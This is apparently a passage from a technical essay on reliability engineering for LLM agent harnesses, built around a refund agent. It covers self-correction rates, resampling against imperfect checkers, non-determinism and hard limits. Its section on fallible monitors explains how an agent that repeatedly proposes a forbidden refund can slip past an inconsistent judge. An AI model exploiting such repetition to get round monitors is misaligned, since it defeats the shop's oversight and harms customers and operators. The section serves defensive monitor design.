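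| Result | Good regulation | What "model" means |
|---|---|---|
| Conant and Ashby | Outcomes are as predictable as possible | Each system state has one fixed response |
| Internal model principle | The error disappears for a given class of disturbances | The controller contains a copy of what generates the disturbance |
| Ruffini | The world's output has a shorter description | Knowing the regulator shortens the description of the world |
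| Virgo and colleagues | The system stays among the good states | An observer can attribute consistent beliefs to the regulator |

None of these theorems shows that every harness needs a simulator. A harness can enforce the 200-dollar cap without predicting what customers will do, because the code can block the forbidden payment directly. The 48-hour deadline does need a model, even if only of two delays, because the harness has to act before the violation is visible. Conant and Ashby note that a changing system needs a changing model, so if supervisors start taking 12 hours instead of eight, the filter has to send them the claim by hour 36.

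## Repeating attempts: when correction converges and when it does harm

If a check fails before anything irreversible has happened, the harness can prompt the agent to try again. Suppose the refund agent sorts claims into valid and invalid before paying any of them, and the harness prompts it to review each decision. Let f be the chance that a round of review corrects a wrong decision, and b the chance that it overturns a right one.

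Suppose the agent has sorted 80 of 100 claims correctly, f is 0.20 and b is 0.10. The first round fixes four of the 20 wrong decisions but spoils eight of the 80 right ones, which leaves 76 right. If p(t) is the share of right answers after t rounds, then

p(t+1) = (1 − b)·p(t) + f·(1 − p(t))

Accuracy stops changing when a round spoils as many answers as it fixes, which happens at p = f / (f + b).

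| Round | b = 0.10 | b = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 76% | 83.2% |
| 2 | 73.2% | 85.7% |
| 3 | 71.2% | 87.7% |
| Limit | 66.7% | 95.2% |

Each round multiplies the distance from the limit by 1 − f − b, much as the feedback loop in the first section shrank its error by a fixed factor. The limit here is the point where the two rates balance, rather than the target that the earlier loop settled on.

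The limit doesn't depend on the starting accuracy. With f = 0.20 and b = 0.10, an agent that starts at 50% rises towards 67%, while one that starts at 80% falls towards it. A round raises accuracy only if f/b is greater than p/(1 − p). As Reitich (2026) points out in *Correction and Corruption*, p/(1 − p) is 3 at 75% accuracy and 19 at 95%. At 95%, a review that spoils more than one in 19 right answers lowers accuracy even if it fixes every wrong one.

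### When the two rates stay constant

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived the same limit and tested it on eight models over five rounds. They estimated both rates from a single round, and the resulting curve closely matched the accuracy they measured. When they changed the starting accuracy, the final accuracy stayed the same. Their models saw only the latest answer in each round, which helps keep the rates constant. An agent whose context contains every earlier attempt may behave differently.

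The average f can also change because some errors are harder to fix than others. Suppose b is zero and the refund agent can fix only half of its wrong decisions, each with a 40% chance per round. The first round fixes 20% of the wrong decisions, the second 15% of those that remain, and the third about 11%, because a smaller share of them is fixable each time. Starting from 80%, accuracy approaches 90%, whereas it would approach 100% if f stayed at 0.20.

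*MarkovScale* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) allows for such differences by training small networks to estimate the starting accuracy and both rates for each question. The system skips revision if the starting accuracy is already above the limit, and otherwise stops when the predicted accuracy reaches a target. With f = 0.20 and b = 0.01, an agent that starts at 80% needs five rounds to reach 90% and six more to reach 94%.

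The rates also depend on the whole procedure, not just the model. In one of Reitich's experiments, Llama 3.2 solved 500 arithmetic problems, then solved them again after reading Mistral's worked solutions. It fixed 32 of its 81 wrong answers but spoiled 114 of its 419 right ones, so its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. When the models swapped roles, Mistral fixed 263 of its 327 wrong answers and spoiled only 10 of its 173 right ones, raising its accuracy from 34.6% to 85.2%. A shop therefore needs to measure f and b with its own model, prompts and claims.

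### What happens when a model reviews its own answers

Huang and colleagues gave an early warning about self-correction in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023). According to Reitich's account, GPT-4 correctly answered 191 of 200 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, but only 183 were right after it reviewed its answers. f and b can't be calculated from these totals, but the review must have spoiled at least eight right answers. When the researchers used the answer key so that GPT-4 revised only its wrong answers, 195 were right. GPT-4 had fixed four of its nine errors, and b was zero by design.

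Newer models have the same problem. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) studied 29 open-weight models on reading questions, school mathematics and causal reasoning. Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and task, and its effect depended on the starting accuracy.

| | Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | Llama-3.1-70B, reading questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right before revision | 17.4% | 89.3% |
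| Wrong answers fixed (f) | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| Right answers spoiled (b) | 19.1% | 5.4% |
| Right after revision | 43.0% | 88.2% |
| Limit if both rates stay constant | 64.7% | 86.5% |

Both models corrected the same share of their wrong answers. The larger model changed a much smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones, but it still lost accuracy because it had so many more right answers to begin with.

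In a test of 11 models on the reading questions, all five prompts to reconsider lowered average accuracy, and the neutral one lowered it least. More forceful prompts produced more harmful changes than helpful ones. This resembles the overshoot from setting a controller's gain too high.

The rates can also change from round to round. In *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues, 2025), six models revised their answers up to five times. When the models wrote free text, accuracy rose quickly in the first one or two rounds, then often levelled off or fell as they replaced more right answers with wrong ones. When they chose from a fixed list, they changed few answers, right or wrong, and improved more slowly. An agent writes free text when it drafts a reply but chooses from a list when it selects a tool, so the two tasks may need different limits on revision.

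In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) gave three older models 500 of the harder GSM8K problems and asked them to correct their errors. DeepSeek-Chat got 94% right at first and fixed 5 of its 30 errors (17%). GPT-3.5 got 66.4% right and fixed 45 of 168 (27%), and Claude 3 Haiku got 70.4% right and fixed 43 of 148 (29%). Li suggests that stronger models make deeper errors that are harder to correct. The evidence for this is weak because DeepSeek made only 30 errors, so its true correction rate could be anywhere from 6% to 35%.

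Li's experiment measures f but not b, because it tested only wrong answers. But we can use its counts to calculate how many right answers each model could have spoiled before review stopped improving accuracy. If DeepSeek had reviewed all 500 answers, its five corrections would have raised accuracy only if it spoiled fewer than five of its 470 right answers, or about 1%. GPT-3.5 could have spoiled up to 13% of its right answers and still improved its accuracy.

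### CyberCorrect

A harness can try to reduce b by detecting when a revision has made an answer worse and restoring the earlier version. In *CyberCorrect*, Wu, Liu and Shu (2026) built such a system and described it in terms of control theory. Its sensor is an error detector that combines three signals into a score: how much five independently generated answers disagree, how unsure the model says it is about each step, and whether each step follows from the one before. A controller then writes an instruction for the type of error detected, such as to redo the arithmetic in step 2.

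The system stops after three rounds, or earlier if the error score changes by less than 0.05. If the score rises by more than 0.1, the system restores the previous version. If the model changes its answer and then changes it back in the next round, the system chooses the saved version with the lowest score.

Wu and colleagues tested CyberCorrect with GPT-4 on 440 reasoning tasks they built themselves. They define the overshoot rate as the share of tasks in which the error score rose by more than 0.1 after a correction, and the oscillation rate as the share in which the answer switched back and forth. Chain-of-Verification, the strongest earlier method they tested, breaks the checking into smaller questions.

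| | Right answers | Overshoot | Oscillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 58.4% | – | – |
| "Please reconsider" | 61.2% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
| Chain-of-Verification | 73.6% | 13.9% | 8.4% |
| CyberCorrect | 79.8% | 8.2% | 3.6% |
| Without the error detector | 72.4% | 19.3% | 12.1% |
| Without targeted instructions | 74.2% | 14.8% | 8.7% |
| Without the stopping component | 76.7% | 17.5% | 10.3% |
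| Without rollback | 77.1% | 15.6% | 4.2% |

The detector contributed most to accuracy, while rollback added 2.7 points. The overshoot figures are weaker evidence than the accuracy figures, because the detector's score both triggers the rollback and defines overshoot. If the detector misses a change from a right answer to a wrong one, the change isn't counted as overshoot and rollback can't undo it.

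The benchmark also suits the system unusually well. GPT-4 generated the tasks, and 360 of them contain one planted error of a kind the detector is designed to classify. Planted errors may be easier to find than a model's own, which often come from a misunderstanding that affects the whole answer. CyberCorrect led Chain-of-Verification by 6.2 points on this benchmark but by 3.2 points on two public ones. In a separate test of the round limit, accuracy was 73.4% with a limit of one round, 78.2% with two, 79.8% with three and 79.6% with four.

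### Feedback from outside the model

In Huang and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 improved only when an answer key determined which answers it should revise. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) tested this kind of help on five models answering four-choice questions. Telling a model whether its first answer was right raised its accuracy by 1.1 to 7.4 points over unaided self-review. That gain is modest, since a model told that its answer is wrong can guess among the other three and be right a third of the time. Further rounds without new outside information added almost nothing.

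A signal that locates the error may help more. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) concluded that models mainly had trouble finding mistakes, rather than correcting them once they knew where they were. But the location has to be accurate. When Li gave models their own guesses about where their errors were, GPT-3.5 corrected 15.5% of its errors instead of 26.8%, and Claude 3 Haiku corrected 12.8% instead of 29.1%. Li writes that these hints hurt all three models, but DeepSeek's corrections rose from five to eight.

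Test output is useful because it doesn't depend on the model's assessment of its own work, and it often shows where a failure occurred. A harness can also use it to determine when to stop revising a program. Reitich had Llama 3.2 revise 357 programs that already passed their tests, and the revision broke 28 of them. When the prompt also included material from Mistral, revision broke 100. A harness that stopped once the tests passed would have avoided this damage.

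The Guardian Agent Bench results for Claude Opus 4.5, a recent model, give a rough estimate of both rates. The guards corrected 30 of 151 failures and spoiled two of 429 successes, so f is about 20% and b is about 0.5%. Feedback on a specific rejected call apparently did much less damage than a general request to reconsider. These rates would put the limit at about 98%, but further rounds would be unlikely to reach it because the remaining failures are probably harder to fix than the first 30. The guards also judged calls before the tools ran, so the result doesn't measure how well the model would repair its work from test output.

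### A checker that passes some wrong answers

The harness can also generate new answers until a checker accepts one, instead of revising the same answer. Suppose each attempt has a 30% chance of being right, and the checker passes every right answer and 10% of wrong ones. Right answers that pass make up 30% of attempts and wrong answers that pass make up 7%, so 30/37, or 81%, of accepted answers are right. More attempts raise the chance that the checker accepts an answer, but the share of accepted answers that are right stays at 81%.

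| Maximum attempts | Right answer accepted | Wrong answer accepted | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 7.0% | 63.0% |
| 3 | 60.8% | 14.2% | 25.0% |
| 5 | 73.0% | 17.0% | 9.9% |
| 10 | 80.3% | 18.7% | 1.0% |

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the general formula behind this table. If a is the chance that an attempt is right and passes, and s the chance that it passes at all, the chance of accepting a right answer within N attempts is

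(a/s) · (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The ceiling a/s rises only if the agent's attempts or the checker's decisions improve. If the checker passed 1% of wrong answers instead of 10%, about 98% of accepted answers would be right.

The 81% figure assumes that every task is equally hard. Suppose attempts succeed 55% of the time on half the tasks and 5% of the time on the other half. The average is still 30%, and 81% of the answers accepted on the first attempt are still right. But most easy tasks soon get an accepted answer and leave the loop, so later accepted answers come mostly from the hard tasks, where only about 34% are right. If the harness keeps trying until every task has an accepted answer, only 63% of those answers are right. Allowing more attempts can therefore make accepted answers less reliable.

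Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in code. They accepted programs that passed a benchmark's original tests, then used a larger set of hidden tests to find out which were correct. Weaker models wrote more programs that passed the first tests but failed the second. Some of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries. When the researchers subtracted a penalty for each accepted wrong program, the best number of attempts was often below 10. For a weak model with a high penalty, the best number could be zero.

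Asking the checker several times doesn't always help. Suppose a language model passes 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones when asked once, but a majority vote over many calls passes 90% and 25%. The vote increases wrong acceptances by a larger factor than right ones. If 30% of attempts are right, the share of accepted answers that are right falls from 63% to 61%. Iyengar found that voting by real judges lowered this share on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, where a third of wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight judges. Voting didn't lower it on GPQA, a set of science questions.

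### The 4/δ bound

A perfect checker eliminates false acceptances, but the loop may still take a long time. *The 4/δ Bound* (Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues, 2025) analyses loops in which a language model writes software and a formal verifier checks it mathematically. The work must pass four stages in order: writing the code, compiling it, finding invariants (statements that remain true each time a program loop repeats) and satisfying a solver.

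Suppose each try passes the current stage with probability at least δ, independently of earlier tries. If that probability is exactly δ, a stage takes 1/δ tries on average. The four stages therefore take an average of at most

1/δ + 1/δ + 1/δ + 1/δ = 4/δ

tries, or 16 at δ = 0.25. If δ is above zero, the loop finishes with probability 1.

The paper reports more than 90,000 trials with δ between 0.1 and 0.9. Every trial finished, and the average number of tries closely matched 4/δ. But the trials were simulations with no language model or verifier. Each one added up four random waiting times drawn from the distribution the theorem assumes, so the agreement confirms the arithmetic but is not evidence that real models behave this way.

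The 4/δ bound limits only the average number of tries, although Dantas and colleagues also describe it as a ceiling. At δ = 0.25, about 40% of runs need more than 16 tries and about 4% need more than 30. A team that stopped every run after 16 tries would abandon many that would have succeeded.

The average number of tries is much higher if δ varies between tasks. If δ is 0.45 for half the tasks and 0.05 for the other half, its mean is still 0.25, but the average number of tries is 44. If one task in a hundred has a stage the model can never pass, the average is infinite, and the loop never ends on that task unless something else stops it.

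Iyengar's data suggest that such tasks are common. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved a set of 128 competition mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. Based on its success rate on each problem, it would solve only 61% of them at least once in 10 tries, because it almost never solved 44 of them. If all the problems were equally hard, it would solve 96%. Switching models may not help much, since the success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B on the same problems had a correlation of 0.80.

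Attempts at the same task can also depend on each other. If a failed proof stays in the context, the language model may keep producing variations of it. Dantas and colleagues recommend monitoring the success rate and, when it drops, clearing the context or changing how much randomness the language model uses. Their mathematical model also never returns to an earlier stage, but if the solver finds a real bug in the code, the agent has to go back and rewrite the code because retrying the solver stage won't fix it.

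### When to stop

The most reliable rule is to stop revising once a trustworthy check has passed. Asking the model to review a correct result again can only leave it unchanged or spoil it, so stopping keeps b close to zero. For the refund agent, once the order database confirms that a payment went through and the reply matches it, the harness should send the reply without another review.

If no trustworthy check exists, the shop should measure f and b before it adds a review step. It needs to log whether each decision was right before and after the review, because total accuracy doesn't show how many right answers the review spoiled. This takes a large sample if the agent is already accurate. At 95% accuracy and f = 0.20, b has to be below about 1% for the review to help. If the review spoils none of 100 right answers in a test, b could still be as high as 3%. Ruling out a b above 1% takes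 about 300 right answers with none spoiled.

The harness could also review only the decisions that seem likely to benefit. Zhang tested classifiers that used the model's first answer to predict whether revising it would help. For Qwen2.5-7B on reading questions, revising every answer lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising selectively raised it to 86.0%. But the classifier for another model blocked revisions that would have raised its accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%. Zhang calls these results exploratory, so a shop should compare such a filter with never revising and with always revising.

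When the harness asks for new attempts, each rejection is evidence that the task is hard. Take the earlier mixture in which half the tasks have a 55% success rate and half have 5%. Let q be the chance that the next attempt is right, and suppose a right answer is worth 1 and an accepted wrong answer costs C. With a checker that passes 10% of wrong answers, another attempt is worthwhile only if

q > 0.1 · C · (1 − q)

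Before the first attempt, q is 0.30. It falls to about 0.21 after one rejection, 0.14 after two, 0.10 after three and 0.07 after four. The harness should therefore stop after four attempts if C is 1, and after one if C is 4. These limits leave out the cost of running the model, which would reduce the number of attempts further.

The same reasoning applies to a queue of tasks. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) tested a method called reset and discard, which returns unsolved problems to the queue and drops solved ones, against staying with each problem until it is solved. With a perfect checker and a budget of one attempt per problem on average, Llama-3.1-8B solved 81.3% of GSM8K problems with reset and discard and 33.6% when it stayed with each problem. At three attempts per problem, the figures were 99.0% and 98.3%. *Give Up to Get More* (2026) found that models also write longer outputs on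 hard problems, so each attempt uses more tokens, which is another reason to leave those problems until later.

Two or three rounds are a reasonable starting limit for revising a single answer. Free-text answers improved mainly in the first two rounds in the study by Rahmani and colleagues, and CyberCorrect gained nothing from a fourth round. The harness should stop earlier if the agent repeats a previous answer or gets the same error again. It can then try once more with a fresh context or pass the case to a person.

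Between rounds, the harness should save each version with its check result and keep the best one, even if it isn't the latest. Restoring a saved version doesn't reverse a payment, so the refund agent should finish revising before the harness executes the refund.

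## How non-determinism weakens the guarantees

Asking an agent to try again is useful only because the same prompt can produce a different answer. This variation also means that a refund agent may handle a claim properly in testing and mishandle an identical one later. A guarantee that covers everything the model might propose still holds, but variation weakens guarantees about what the model usually does, by an amount that depends on where the variation comes from.

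### Where the variation comes from

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a small piece of text), and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely tokens. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt should always produce the same answer.

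In practice, a model often gives different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that Qwen3-235B, given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Later differences split the responses further, and the most common answer appeared only 78 times.

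The same prompt can produce different outputs because of rounding and the number of other requests on the server. Computers store a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a sum. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, because rounding removes each 4, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch's size affects the order of additions. If two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference in the sums can change which one ranks higher. The server would give the same results for the same batch, but users can't control how many other requests it is handling.

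In an agent, one token can separate a refund from a refusal, and every later step then starts from a different context.

The system also changes over time. A provider can replace the model behind an unchanged name, and Thinking Machines point out that a different GPU or software version can change the numerical results. Stock levels, web pages and customers' wording change too. Running a test 100 times today measures the variation from sampling and batching, but not how next month's model will behave. A measured rate, such as the share of violations a monitor misses, applies only while the model, tools and claims stay much the same.

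### The same task ten times

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) isolated the model's own variation by giving agents ten simulated tools that always returned the same output for the same input. Six models each attempted 19 office tasks ten times, for a total of 1,140 runs at a temperature of 1.0, a common default.

One measure compares the order of tools in two runs. It counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one list into the other, divides by the length of the longer list and subtracts the result from 1. Suppose one run of the refund agent verifies the customer, looks up the order and pays, while another skips the verification. One deletion separates the lists, so their similarity is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. The other measure is the share of distinct argument values at a given step that appear in both runs.

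The order of tool calls had an average similarity of 0.87, and their arguments had an average similarity of 0.69. The agents' final messages matched word for word less than 5% of the time. Combinations of model and task with a tool-order similarity of at least 0.90 produced correct results in 90.2% of runs, compared with 61.2% for the rest.

Yagubyan found no clear relation between argument consistency and success, and concluded that variation in arguments is harmless. That conclusion is too broad for an agent that handles money, because the measure can give harmful and harmless variation the same score. If two refund calls name the same order but different amounts, 120 and 150 dollars, they share one of three distinct values, so their consistency is 0.33. Two calls that name the same order and differ only in the wording of a note also score 0.33, though neither pays the wrong amount.

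When runs differed, the first difference came in the first two steps 60% of the time, so Yagubyan recommends comparing those steps with a reference run. But the runs were short, averaging 1.9 tool calls on easy tasks and 3.0 on hard ones, so most differences had to come early. The check wouldn't cover the refund agent's payment, which is usually the last step.

Vague requests, such as "What should I focus on this week?", lowered argument consistency from 0.72 to 0.52. Yagubyan argues that making tasks clearer improves consistency more than changing the model. The evidence for this is thin, because the difference between models was larger, with averages from 0.57 to 0.81, although that difference could be due to chance. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be more or less consistent.

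### Which guarantees survive

A hard limit still holds when the model is non-deterministic because it doesn't depend on how likely the model is to propose a particular call. If the model proposes an unapproved $260 refund in 1 run out of 100, and an update raises that to 60 out of 100, the code blocks every one of those refunds before and after the update.

| Guarantee | Where it holds | What can break it |
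|---|---|---|
| Code checks every refund against the cap | Every run | A wrong rule, a bad record or a payment route without the check |
| A handwritten filter sends claims to a supervisor in time for the 48-hour deadline | Every run in which the delays stay within their limits | A supervisor who takes longer than expected |
| A learned model predicts a 12.5% risk of a violation | On average over many similar runs | Too little data, or a new model, tool or kind of claim |
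| The agent completes 90% of its tasks | On average over many similar runs | A new model, tool or kind of claim |
| The expected distance from the goal never grows | On average | One run can still move away from the goal |

Even an exact guarantee about each call may not guarantee what the shop wants for the whole run. The cap limits each refund to 200 dollars, but an agent that refunds 150 dollars on each of five orders pays out 750 dollars. To limit the total, the code has to store the amount already refunded and check each new refund against what remains of the limit.

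Probabilistic guarantees weaken as an agent takes more steps. If each of 20 steps independently succeeds 99% of the time, all 20 succeed in only 82% of runs. An agent's steps are rarely independent, but the chance that at least one fails cannot exceed the sum of the steps' individual failure chances, which is 20% here. To keep that sum to 1%, each step can fail at most once in 2,000 tries on average.

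### Stability with a language model in the loop

In *Large Language Models in the Loop*, Du and Chan (2026) survey language models that help control vehicles, robots, power grids and other physical systems. They recommend using the model as a slow supervisor that sets targets and limits every few seconds or minutes, while a conventional controller with proven stability runs the machine.

They also outline how a stability proof could work. Suppose the model supplies θ* + δ, where θ* is the ideal setting and δ is the model's error. If the controller's command changes by at most a constant L times the size of δ, a bounded error causes a bounded disturbance. Many controlled systems are input-to-state stable, meaning that bounded disturbances cause only bounded deviations. Such a system stays within a region whose size depends on the model's error and the time between the model's decisions.

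Du and Chan call this "a design template, not a theorem", because each system has to satisfy the assumptions separately. The bound on δ is the hardest to satisfy. A model can be confident when it is wrong, so engineers can't infer its error rate from the probabilities it assigns. Du and Chan report that almost no stability proofs exist for systems with a language model in the loop.

The template allows a bound on δ that holds only with some probability, but that probability applies to each decision. If the error stays within its bound 99% of the time, and the decisions are independent, there is a 63% chance that it exceeds the bound at least once in 100 decisions.

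The existing guarantees come from components other than the model. They are strongest when the model writes control code that engineers verify before it runs. When a conventional controller or safety filter can override the model's output, the guarantee comes from that controller or filter. RT-2, a model that generates a robot's actions directly, has essentially no formal guarantee.

The template also fits a refund agent poorly. A small change in a customer's wording can turn a refusal into a payment, so no useful L relates the size of an error to its effect. The shop's hard limits are closer to the safety filter, which works no matter how large the model's error is.

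### Feedback that reacts to noise

The feedback loop in the first section had a steady disturbance d. Suppose the output now also contains random noise w with variance σ², independent from one step to the next:

y(t) = u(t) + d + w(t)

The controller measures only the total, so it corrects for the noise as well as for d. Let x(t) be the distance of the input u from its ideal value, 10 − d. The output is off target by x + w, and the next correction gives

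x(t+1) = x(t) − k(x(t) + w(t)) = (1 − k)·x(t) − k·w(t)

Once the loop has settled, x has the same variance X at every step:

X = (1 − k)²·X + k²σ²

X = kσ² / (2 − k)

Each output contains fresh noise in addition to x, so the variance of its error is

X + σ² = 2σ² / (2 − k)

*Run-to-Run Control of Static Systems* (Kosut, deRoover and colleagues) derives the same formula for factories that adjust a machine's settings after each production run. At k = 1, where each step corrects the whole measured error, the variance is twice that of the noise.

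The statistician W. Edwards Deming demonstrated this with an experiment, described by the Deming Institute, in which someone drops marbles through a funnel and tries to get them to stop near a target. One of the four rules in Quality America's *Tampering Effects and Diagnosis* is to move the funnel after each drop by the exact opposite of the last error. Suppose a fixed funnel, aimed at the target, would drop three marbles 2 cm to the right, 1 cm to the left and 1 cm to the right. With the same random deviations, the rule produces errors of 2 cm to the right, 3 cm to the left and 2 cm to the right. Reshef notes in *Tampering with a System vs. System Improvement* that the system stays stable but its variance is larger.

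A manager can make this mistake with the refund agent. Suppose the agent refers an average of 50 claims a day to supervisors, and the number varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 7. Every evening, the manager edits the agent's instructions to offset that day's difference from 50. Even if each edit has exactly the intended effect, the standard deviation rises to about 10. If the supervisors can handle 64 claims a day, they are overloaded on about 8% of days instead of 2%.

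Feedback is still worth having when there is a steady offset to remove. Without feedback, an offset b gives a mean squared error of b² + σ². Correction therefore helps only if

b² > σ² · k / (2 − k)

| k | Error variance, if the noise variance is 1 | Offset above which correction helps | Steps to remove 95% of an offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.05 | 0.23 | 29 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.58 | 5 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
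| 1.5 | 4.00 | 1.73 | 5 |

The offsets are in standard deviations of the noise. A small k adds little variance but removes the offset slowly. In Kosut and colleagues' simulation of silicon wafer production, the loop settled after two runs at k = 1 and after about 30 at k = 0.1.

Macgregor (1990), in *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment*, objects that the funnel's conditions are uncommon in continuous process industries, where feedback has worked very well for decades. A controller can usefully correct a disturbance that lasts for many measurements. An agent can make both lasting and random errors. A misread policy will affect the next claim too, while a random slip may not happen again. Rerunning the same claim several times before changing the instructions helps to tell the two apart.

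The warning against reacting to single results doesn't apply to hard limits. The code should block every unapproved 260-dollar refund, so if even one goes out, the code has a gap and the shop should look for the cause immediately.

### Repeated chances against a fallible monitor

If a monitor has a 5% chance of missing each violating proposal, independently of the others, it has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of missing at least one of 20 such proposals.

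| Violating proposals | 5% missed | 1% missed | 0.1% missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 23% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 64% | 18% | 2% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% | 10% |

These rows count only violating proposals, which are usually a small fraction of an agent's calls. In the earlier shop example, one call in 100 breaks policy. If the monitor misses 5% of violations, a conversation of 20 calls has about a 1% chance of an undetected violation. But the shop makes 10,000 calls a day, so at least one violation gets through on more than 99% of days.

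Ending the run early reduces the exposure. If the harness stops an agent after its third denial, the probability that at least one violating proposal gets through before the stop is 1 − 0.95³, or 14%, however many proposals the agent would have made. But a persistent customer can start again if a new conversation resets the count, so the shop should also count denials by customer and by order.

### A monitor that changes its verdict

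A model judge can vary for the same reasons as the agent, so it may block an action on one run and allow it on the next. Böckeler's model reviews similarly differed when she ran them twice.

Judges with the same average miss rate can differ in how often they let a violation through when an agent repeats it. The judges in the table below all miss 5% of violations when they check each case once. The last two columns show the chance that a forbidden refund gets through if the agent keeps proposing it.

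| How the judge misses violations | Within 3 tries | Within 20 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Each verdict has a 5% chance of being wrong | 14% | 64% |
| It misses 10% of violations half the time and always catches the rest | 9% | 10% |
| It always misses 5% of violations and always catches the rest | 5% | 5% |

With the judge in the middle row, an agent that proposes one of the borderline refunds three times has an 88% chance of getting it approved. The shop can find out which pattern its judge follows by running the judge several times on each labelled case.

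The harness can also store a verdict and reuse it when the agent repeats the same call in the same circumstances, so that retrying does not change the verdict. But a call with slightly different arguments counts as new, and the harness keeps applying a wrong verdict for as long as it is stored.

Inconsistent verdicts also affect honest customers. Two people with the same broken headphones may get different answers, and the shop couldn't point to any difference between their claims to explain why.

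### Making inference repeatable

Thinking Machines removed the batching effect by rewriting the model's operations so that each request's numbers are added in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers about Feynman were then identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26, although the team hadn't optimised its version much.

Only whoever runs the server can make this change, so a shop that buys access to a model depends on its provider to make it. Even then, the output is repeatable only when the input is identical, so a customer who adds a sentence to a complaint may still get a different decision. Repeatable inference helps engineers replay a failure exactly, but it makes a plain retry useless at temperature zero, because the agent will repeat its mistake until something in the context changes.

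### Confining the variation

A harness can instead control which results take effect while letting the model's work vary. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, 2026) calls this a deterministic envelope. Before a run, engineers fix the starting state, the properties of the result that matter and the conditions for accepting it. The model can then work in any order, but its result takes effect only if it meets those conditions. Two results count as equivalent if they have the same values for the properties that matter.

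In their example, an agent adds a check for invalid bank account numbers to a payment program. In one run it writes code that passes every condition. In another it uses a software library that isn't on the approved list, so the exit check rejects the result. A third run's code differs from the first's but has the same relevant properties, so it also passes. But the requirement doesn't specify whether account numbers may contain lowercase letters, so two runs could produce programs that pass every test even though one accepts a customer's account number and the other rejects it.

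For the refund agent, ordinary code could handle the identity check, look up the price and make the payment. The model would only read the complaint and classify the goods as faulty, not faulty or unclear. The amount and the order of steps would no longer vary. This design is less flexible, because a request to exchange one item and return another fits none of the three answers, and the code would have to pass the case to a person.

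Mandl and colleagues haven't tested their design, but they cite experiments by Dhage on regulated tasks. In those experiments, fixing the sequence of states, forcing the choice of tools and validating the output had mixed effects on repeatability. Checking the whole plan against a required format before any tool ran removed the remaining variation in most configurations.

The design also depends on isolation, because a result can't be held for approval once it has taken effect. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, for example, edits a separate copy of the code and can't merge its own changes. The refund agent could similarly prepare a payment as a draft. An email takes effect as soon as it is sent, so it has to be checked first. Mandl and colleagues recommend choosing controls based on how reversible an effect is and how easy the result is to check.

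| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Give the model wide freedom and accept results automatically | Accept results, then review them later or by sampling |
| Irreversible | Keep the model's part small and check strictly before the effect | Require a person's approval, or don't use a model |

An exit check that is itself a language model reintroduces non-determinism. Mandl and colleagues leave open when such a check can still be reliable.

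### What voting improves

The harness can also run the classification several times and take the majority answer. Three runs cost about three times as much as one. If the model has a 90% chance of being right on every claim, and the runs are independent, the majority answer from three runs is right 97.2% of the time.

The gain disappears if the errors are concentrated in certain claims. Suppose that, out of 100 claims, the model always gets 80 right, gets ten right 80% of the time and gets the other ten right 20% of the time. Its average accuracy is again 90%. A majority vote raises accuracy on the ten easier claims from 80% to 89.6% but lowers it on the ten harder ones from 20% to 10.4%, so the average stays at 90%. Voting does make the agent more consistent, because two majority votes would disagree on an average of 3.7 of the 100 claims, compared with 6.4 for two single runs.

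### Repeatable errors

In Yagubyan's study, nearly one run in ten was incorrect even in the more consistent group. Getting the same answer twice shows that the process is stable, but both runs may have made the same mistake.

Suppose the shop accepts returns within 30 days of delivery, but the model counts from the day of the order in 60% of runs. Each day, 50 claims arrive within 30 days of delivery but more than 30 days after the order. An agent whose answers vary between runs wrongly refuses about 30 of them. A repeatable agent that always gives the model's most common answer refuses all 50. If the model made the mistake in only 40% of runs, the repeatable agent would refuse none of these claims, and the varying agent would refuse about 20.

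Hard limits have the same weakness. If someone types 2,000 instead of 200 into the refund code, the harness enforces the wrong cap on every run. An attacker who finds one gap in a repeatable check can also keep using it.

A repeatable fault is easier to find and fix because one test case reproduces it. To make faults traceable when the model's output varies, Mandl and colleagues recommend recording the prompt, the model version, its settings, the tools and their permissions, along with each run's steps and check results. With that record, the shop can find out which rule and which data allowed a refund, even if the model never produces the same conversation again.

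## Testing whether a guarded agent is reliable

Before a shop lets its refund agent handle real money, it needs evidence of how reliably the agent works with the shop's own tools and guards. A provider's benchmark score doesn't measure this. The shop can measure it with an acceptance test, in which it sets the pass marks before seeing any results. For example, it might require that no unapproved refund goes out, that the agent handles at least 90% of claims correctly, and that the guards block at most 1% of legitimate tool calls.

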